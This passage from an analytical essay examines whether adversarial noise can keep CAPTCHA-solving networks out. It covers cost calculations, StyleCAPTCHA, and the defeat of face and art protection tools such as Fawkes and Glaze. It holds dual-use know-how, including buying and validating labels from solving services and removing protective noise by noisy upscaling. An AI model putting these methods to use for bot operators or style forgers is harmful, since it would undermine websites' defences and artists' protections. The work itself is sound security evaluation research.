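Litman and Hajaj let the site compute new noise directly on the retrained network. A real site has no such access, and a real operator can retrain after the site's latest change. A short argument suggests that the operator should then win:

1. People can read the challenge, so the image still contains enough information to answer it.
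2. The operator can buy correct answers from people and use them as labels.
3. If the site always perturbs its images in the same way, the noise is a pattern that a network can learn.
4. The operator can wait until the site has committed to its noise and retrain afterwards.

If all four premises hold, a perturbation can only delay the solver. But each premise has exceptions, and the length of the delay depends on them.

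### What people can read and what networks can learn

People can solve the perturbed images, so the answer is in them, but an operator may not be able to train a network to find it. In the toy model from the background, the strong feature can represent the cue people use, and the 100 weak features can represent details that only a network uses. The site may shift each feature by up to 0.25, and a positive score means a correct answer. In the table, the first noise targets the original solver, and the second targets the solver after the operator retrains it on the first.

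| Solver | Weight of each weak feature | Clean image | First noise | Second noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 2 | −0.75 | 4.25 |
| Retrained on the first noise | −0.1 | 0 | 2.25 | −2.75 |
| Strong feature only | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second noise defeats the retrained solver, but the original solver scores 4.25 on it, more than twice its score on a clean image. An operator who kept both solvers and averaged their scores would get 0.75 on either noise, the same as the third solver, because the average of 0.1 and −0.1 is 0. A site that alternates between two kinds of noise therefore gives the operator what they need to train a solver that resists both.

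If each weak feature has weight w, the lowest score the site can force is

0.75 + 100 × (0.1w − 0.25|w|) = 0.75 + 10w − 25|w|.

The site can do the least damage when w = 0, but the score stays positive even on a perturbed image for any w between about −0.021 and 0.05, so the solver can keep some information from the weak features. With w = 0.04, for example, it scores 1.4 on a clean image and at least 0.15 on a perturbed one.

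Photographs give a site its best case for disputing the first premise. People easily recognise a dog under adversarial noise, but nobody can simply specify for a network which features of the dog are the strong ones. Networks trained to resist such noise have remained less accurate on noisy photographs than ordinary networks are on clean ones. They also tend to lose accuracy on clean photographs, a drawback that *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) associates with existing defences against adversarial examples.

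This gap helps a CAPTCHA site less than it might seem. Researchers usually measure it with noise computed on the network they are testing, but a site can't compute noise on a solver's network. A solver also doesn't need to be as accurate as people, since a success rate of a few per cent is enough. And the letters of a text CAPTCHA are far simpler than photographs in 1,000 categories, so a network has a better chance of learning shapes that survive the noise.

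### Buying labels

Human solving services are cheap. Capterra's *2Captcha Software Pricing, Alternatives & More 2026* (2026) lists a starting price of $0.50 per 1,000 image CAPTCHAs at 2Captcha, with no monthly fee. AIMultiple lists $1.50 per 1,000 results for Bright Data, which combines CAPTCHA solving with a proxy network. These prices are well below the 0.5 to 2 cents per challenge ($5 to $20 per 1,000) that Wang and colleagues estimated, probably because puzzles that require clicking or dragging cost more to solve than those that require typing a few letters. Demand is also large. *C-FRAME*, a measurement system based on a study of human-driven CAPTCHA farms, recorded 425,257 attacks on 1,417 websites in 92 days.

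A site has more room to interfere with the quality of the labels than with their price. According to Capterra, AI answers most of 2Captcha's requests, and people take the ones it is unsure of. If adversarial noise makes that AI confidently wrong, no person ever sees the image and the operator pays for a wrong label. A site could also put its own staff among the workers and have them type wrong answers. 2Captcha lets anyone join, which is how the developers of Halligan tested their solver on the service's tasks in the field study for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*

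But the operator can check every bought answer by submitting it to the site. If the site accepts the answer, the label is almost certainly correct. To remove this check, the site would have to let some suspected bots in after a wrong answer, tolerate them for a while, and block their accounts later.

When the operator submits the answers, each accepted one passes a challenge as well as providing a label. An operator who uses a human solving service while the automated solver isn't working therefore collects a training set at no extra cost.

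### The order of moves

The other two premises concern timing. Let L(f, n) be the share of challenges that solver f gets wrong when the site uses noise n. The operator wants L to be small and the site wants it to be large. For any set of solvers and any set of noises,

maxₙ min_f L(f, n) ≤ min_f maxₙ L(f, n).

On the left of the inequality, the site commits to its noise and the operator then picks the best solver for it. On the right, the operator commits to a solver and the site then picks the noise that solver handles worst. The inequality means that neither party does worse by moving last than by moving first.

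In the toy model, if only the original and retrained solvers exist, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so whoever moves last wins every challenge. If the operator also has the solver that uses only the strong feature, both sides are 0 and the order doesn't matter. The closer a real solver comes to using only the strong feature, the less the site gains from frequent updates.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain why it helps so much to train a network after the other party has fixed its noise. In ordinary adversarial training, the noise depends on the network and changes whenever the network does. Once the noise is fixed, the network only has to learn to handle that noise, which is much easier. A solver can train on a site's old challenges as it would on any other set of labelled pictures.

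Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concede that secret randomness might protect against an attacker who retrains. If each person's software perturbed pictures in its own secret way, a network trained on one person's noise might learn little about anyone else's. In 2021 no existing tool worked like this, and they called designing one an open problem. A CAPTCHA site could similarly draw a new secret setting for every challenge, but it issues so many challenges that an attacker could collect examples of thousands of settings. The secrecy would protect the site only if a network trained on all those examples still failed on new settings.

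On the last premise, the literature on adversarial examples seems to favour the site. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues write that test-time attacks favour whoever alters the input, because the model's owner has to commit first. A CAPTCHA site is the one altering the input, and it can put new noise on each challenge while the solver's weights stay the same until the next retraining.

However, going second helps the site only to the extent that it knows what the operator has done. It sees the solver's answers but not its weights, and even advCAPTCHA could only copy the solver from those answers. The operator can still choose a filter or a different model after seeing the image. Over a few weeks the two take turns, so the practical question is how long each turn lasts and how much it costs.

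### The cost of one cycle

Suppose an operator buys K labels at a price c each and retrains the solver, which raises its success rate by g. Each additional success is worth v to the operator. The labels have paid for themselves after N attempts, where

N × g × v = K × c, so N = K × c / (g × v).

The value v can't be higher than the price of a human answer, because the operator could always buy one instead. If a label costs as much as a bought answer, c and v are equal and cancel out. advCAPTCHA's offline tests supply the other figures, 100,000 labels and a gain of 36 percentage points:

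N = 100,000 / 0.36 ≈ 278,000 attempts.

The developers reported between 100,000 and 1,000,000 attacks a day. At the higher rate, the operator breaks even after about 7 hours, and at the lower rate after just under three days. If the site updates its noise once a week, the operator comes out ahead at either rate.

This is a rough estimate that leaves out several costs and delays:

- The calculation treats computing and programmers' time as free. At $0.50 per 1,000, the labels cost only $50. A full week of attacks at the lower rate brings 252,000 additional successes, worth $126, so the operator gains $76. A programmer who spent a day on the update would probably cost more than that. At the higher rate the gain is about $1,210, and an automated retraining program would make the cycle pay in either case.
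- It also assumes that the solver improves at once. If collecting labels and retraining took more than about four days, an operator at the lower rate would not break even before the next weekly update.
- All the attacks would have to come from one operator. One responsible for a tenth of them would need between 3 and 28 days. A solving service avoids this problem, because it can train one solver and spread the cost over all its customers.
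- The operator may not need to pay for separate labels, or for so many of them. Ye and colleagues adapted their solvers to new text schemes with 500 labels each. If 500 labels brought the same gain, the operator would break even after about 1,400 attempts, or 20 minutes at the lower rate.

An operator who gave up on automated solving would pay about $50 for human answers to 100,000 challenges, so noise that people can read through will not raise the cost of plain image challenges much above this. Human answers do take longer to arrive, and a site could slow them further with short time limits.

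The same figures suggest that a site would have to change its noise within about seven hours of the solver's return to stop an operator who makes a million attempts a day from recovering the cost of 100,000 labels. A site could prepare several substitutes in advance and switch between them, instead of waiting for attackers' answers before each update as advCAPTCHA does. This would work once for each substitute, but an operator who kept the old challenges could then train on all of them together, much like the averaged solvers in the toy model.

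### Changing the style before the solver catches up

A site can also change the style of its pictures periodically. In *StyleCAPTCHA*, Chen, Jiang and Chen (2020) proposed a test in which the visitor sorts ten pictures into human and animal faces. The site repaints every picture in the colours and texture of a reference image, and it switches to a new reference before an attacker has collected enough examples of the old one to retrain a solver. People need no retraining because they can recognise a face in almost any style.

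The repainting uses neural style transfer, which produces a picture x with a low value of

λ_c · L_content(x, c) + λ_s · L_style(x, s).

Here c is the original face and s is the style image. The first loss compares what a trained image network detects at each location in x and c. The second compares which features tend to occur together in x and in s, regardless of location. A smaller λ_c makes the face harder to recognise. Chen and colleagues lowered it until RetinaFace, a leading face detector at the time, gave the human faces an average score below 0.7, its standard cut-off.

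The site shouldn't pick the next style at random, since a solver trained on one style may do well on a similar one. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how much of a classifier's skill carries over:

transferability = 1 − H(C | D(Y)).

Y is a picture in the new style, C is its true class, and D(Y) is the old classifier's score for it. H is the uncertainty about the class, in bits, that remains once the score is known. Transferability is 1 if the old classifier's score fully determines the class and 0 if it gives no information about the class. The site accepts a new style only if the transferability from all earlier styles together is below 0.75.

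Chen and colleagues tested the scheme with 48 styles and three networks already trained on general photographs. One simulated attacker labelled 1,000 pictures of the first style and never retrained. A second labelled another 1,000 after every change of style and continued training on those, while a third retrained on everything collected so far. The last column gives the accuracy per picture raised to the tenth power.

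| Who answers | Choice of styles | Correct per picture | Whole challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Always the same | Over 90% | Over 35% |
| Trained networks | Low transferability | Under 80% | Under 10.7% |
| RetinaFace | Random | 89.6% | 33.3% |
| RetinaFace | Low transferability | 84.6% | 18.8% |
| People (assumed) | Any | 95% | 59.9% |

Changing styles clearly helped. With random changes, the attacker who kept all the old pictures still did well in some periods, so choosing the order carefully helped too. But even the best result is far above the 1.5% limit that Osadchy and colleagues used. If visitors had to pass two challenges, the trained networks would pass at most 1.2% of the time and RetinaFace 3.5%, but only 36% of people would pass. The 95% figure for people is an assumption that Chen and colleagues did not test.

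The protection may also be brief. When the style stayed the same, 1,000 labelled pictures, or only 100 challenges' worth, were enough for over 90% accuracy. The results under 80% therefore presumably describe the time just after a style change, before the attacker has retrained. Chen and colleagues suggest changing the style every few challenges, but a busy site would have to give different visitors different styles to stop operators from pooling what they collect.

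The limit of 0.75 also still allows a solver to be fairly accurate. With two equally common classes, the best possible rule for turning scores into answers has an error rate of at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. At a transferability of 0.75, that uncertainty is 0.25 bits, so the error rate is at most 12.5%. An operator who used a few labelled pictures to readjust the old classifier's cut-offs could get at least 87.5% of pictures right and pass about 26% of challenges. Chen and colleagues found accuracies below 82% for every pair of styles under the limit, but apparently without readjusting the cut-offs. The limit also excluded few pairs, since 2,184 of the 2,256 possible pairs met it.

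An operator might not need the site's pictures to train a solver. Chen and colleagues made their styles with an open-source texture generator, took faces from public collections, and applied the styles with a published style-transfer method. Anyone can combine these to produce labelled training pictures in thousands of styles. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who does this, and such an attacker might well learn to recognise faces in any style.

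### Photographs perturbed against face recognition

Two neighbouring fields have tested similar arguments more thoroughly. In the first, people perturb photographs of themselves before posting them online, so that companies can't use them to train face recognition systems. Fawkes, which had over 500,000 downloads by April 2021, and LowKey both work this way. A system trained on the perturbed photographs should associate the person with features that don't appear in ordinary pictures, and so fail to recognise them in a clean photograph, such as one from a security camera.

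Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested these tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They repeated each experiment with 20 different celebrities as the person who perturbs all their online pictures. The system turned each picture into a list of numbers and gave a new picture the name of its nearest match. An unprepared system misidentified protected people in 55 to 77% of clean pictures, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

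The researchers then ran the tools on public photographs of other people and trained the system to treat clean and perturbed pictures of the same person alike. Afterwards, the system's error rate was no higher for protected people than for anyone else. The researchers only had to be able to run the tools, without knowing how they worked. A separate network learned to tell perturbed photographs from clean ones with 99.8% precision and recall.

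A company could even just wait for newer models. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially affected only the network it was designed to fool. An update in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its new target but failed against MagFace, a model published the month before. LowKey did better, but it failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. People also couldn't solve the problem by switching to the updated tool. When half of a person's pictures carried the old noise and half the new, even the network targeted by the update misidentified the person only 6% of the time.

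Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also tested whether this was peculiar to faces by computing noise on four leading ImageNet networks from about 2015, including VGG-16 and ResNet50. The noise fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones. CAPTCHA sites have the same problem if they keep computing noise on old substitute models. Robust Text CAPTCHA still used VGG19 or ResNet50 in 2021.

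The study also offers a way to avoid losing accuracy on clean pictures. The researchers ran the accurate MagFace model first and passed a picture to a more robust model only if MagFace's confidence was low. When they set the confidence cut-off so that fewer than 2% of clean pictures needed both models, the combination was at least as accurate as MagFace on clean pictures and still resisted most of the noise. Salman and Bicakci's solver uses a similar arrangement, which fails if noise makes the first model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

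Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that "the defender has the upper hand", the same words Osadchy and colleagues used about DeepCAPTCHA. But in the face recognition paper, the defender is the company that trains on perturbed pictures, which corresponds to the operator of a CAPTCHA solver. Both statements can be true because only the CAPTCHA site can keep changing its noise.

### Protective noise on art

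Artists use similar tools to stop others from training image generators to copy their style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They acted as a forger who fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by one artist, all of them protected. They did this for five historical and five contemporary artists and generated pictures from ten prompts each.

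The simulated forger tried four methods. The simplest added a little random noise to each picture before training. The second cleaned the pictures with a diffusion model. The third, noisy upscaling, added random noise and then enlarged each picture with a program trained to remove such noise as it enlarges. The fourth was more complex and required access to the generator's weights.

Five people on Mechanical Turk compared each of the forger's pictures with one from a generator trained on unprotected art. They would prefer the forger's picture about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and close to 0% if it worked perfectly. Noisy upscaling reached a median of over 40% against every tool. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), and the complex method had no significant advantage.

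Glaze's developers reported that its protection survived a forger who compressed each picture as a JPEG before enlarging it. Hönig and colleagues got around the protection just by replacing the compression with random noise. Even with no attempt to remove the protection, replacing the training script from Glaze's own tests with an ordinary one produced pictures that people preferred 30% of the time. An operator who changes a solver's training settings could similarly get past a CAPTCHA whose designers tested it against only one solver.

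New versions of Mist and Glaze followed and also failed. Glaze 2.1 specifically counters the methods in the study, but it can't protect pictures artists have already published with older versions.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a system on the protective noise itself. One of its targets was NightShade, a tool that tries to corrupt an image generator's training by linking an artist's style to unrelated concepts. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed first detects whether a picture is protected, then learns what the noise looks like from publicly available examples, and finally removes it. It detected NightShade's noise with 99.98% accuracy. The second step shows the third premise in practice, since an attacker can run a publicly available tool to generate as many examples of its noise as they want.

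By 2026 an attacker no longer needed to build a special system to remove protective noise from images. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image generators can do it when given a simple text prompt. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, they outperformed earlier purpose-built attacks. A solver operator could pass CAPTCHA images through the same models.

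CAPTCHAs differ from photographs and paintings in ways that help the site. A published painting remains available, so its noise has to withstand every method invented later. A CAPTCHA expires within minutes, so a method invented next month can't pass today's challenge, although an attacker can still use that challenge as training data. The site also sees the answers submitted, whereas an artist seldom learns whether a forger has succeeded. And a site can use more visible noise than most artists would accept on their work.

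Other differences help the solver's operator. The operator can keep collecting new challenges from the site, while a forger has only the pictures the artist has published. A bot can also fail most of its challenges and try again, while a forger needs a picture that satisfies a buyer.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Most published success rates for adversarial CAPTCHAs come from tests against attackers who did little to adapt. Researchers who try to make networks resist adversarial examples ran into this problem much earlier. In their papers the network is the defender, but CAPTCHAs also need to be tested against attackers who adapt.

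*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the agreed rules on what an attacker can do. If the defenders change the defence after testing it, they need a new attack designed for the changed version. Otherwise they have tuned the defence to a known attack, which is like tuning a model on its test data.

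A defence can still fail after its developers report having run such a test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. The developers had all attempted adaptive evaluations, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every defence. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that an attacker always has to tune them to the particular defence.

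Testing a CAPTCHA against a fixed list of filters and standard networks therefore doesn't count as an adaptive test, however long the list is. An adaptive test needs someone who wants the scheme to fail, studies it and looks for its particular weakness. IllusionCAPTCHA and DeepCAPTCHA, for example, both give the visitor a few answers to choose from, and neither team tested a bot that exploits those choices.

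The test must also let the attacker retrain on the scheme's own images and combine this with filtering. The tests of aCAPTCHA and Robust Text CAPTCHA covered only part of this. A fuller test would report the success rate for several numbers of labels, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000. The results would also provide measured values of K and g to replace the borrowed ones in the cost calculation.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. This rule needs a small change for CAPTCHAs, because a bot usually gets only one answer per challenge and can't know which of its solvers is right. In the "LMGW" example from Ye and colleagues, at least one of six solvers read the text under four of the five perturbations (80%), but the best single solver read it under only two (40%). The 80% is an upper limit that an operator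 would reach only by always picking the right solver.

The site should also be allowed to adapt during the test, but only with information it would have in practice. One team could run the site and see only the answers, while another runs the solver and sees only the challenges. The teams would take turns for several rounds, and the researchers would record the success rate after each move and how much time and money the move took. In every round, people would also have to attempt the images given to the solver, because a site trying to keep the solver out may gradually add more noise than its visitors can read through.
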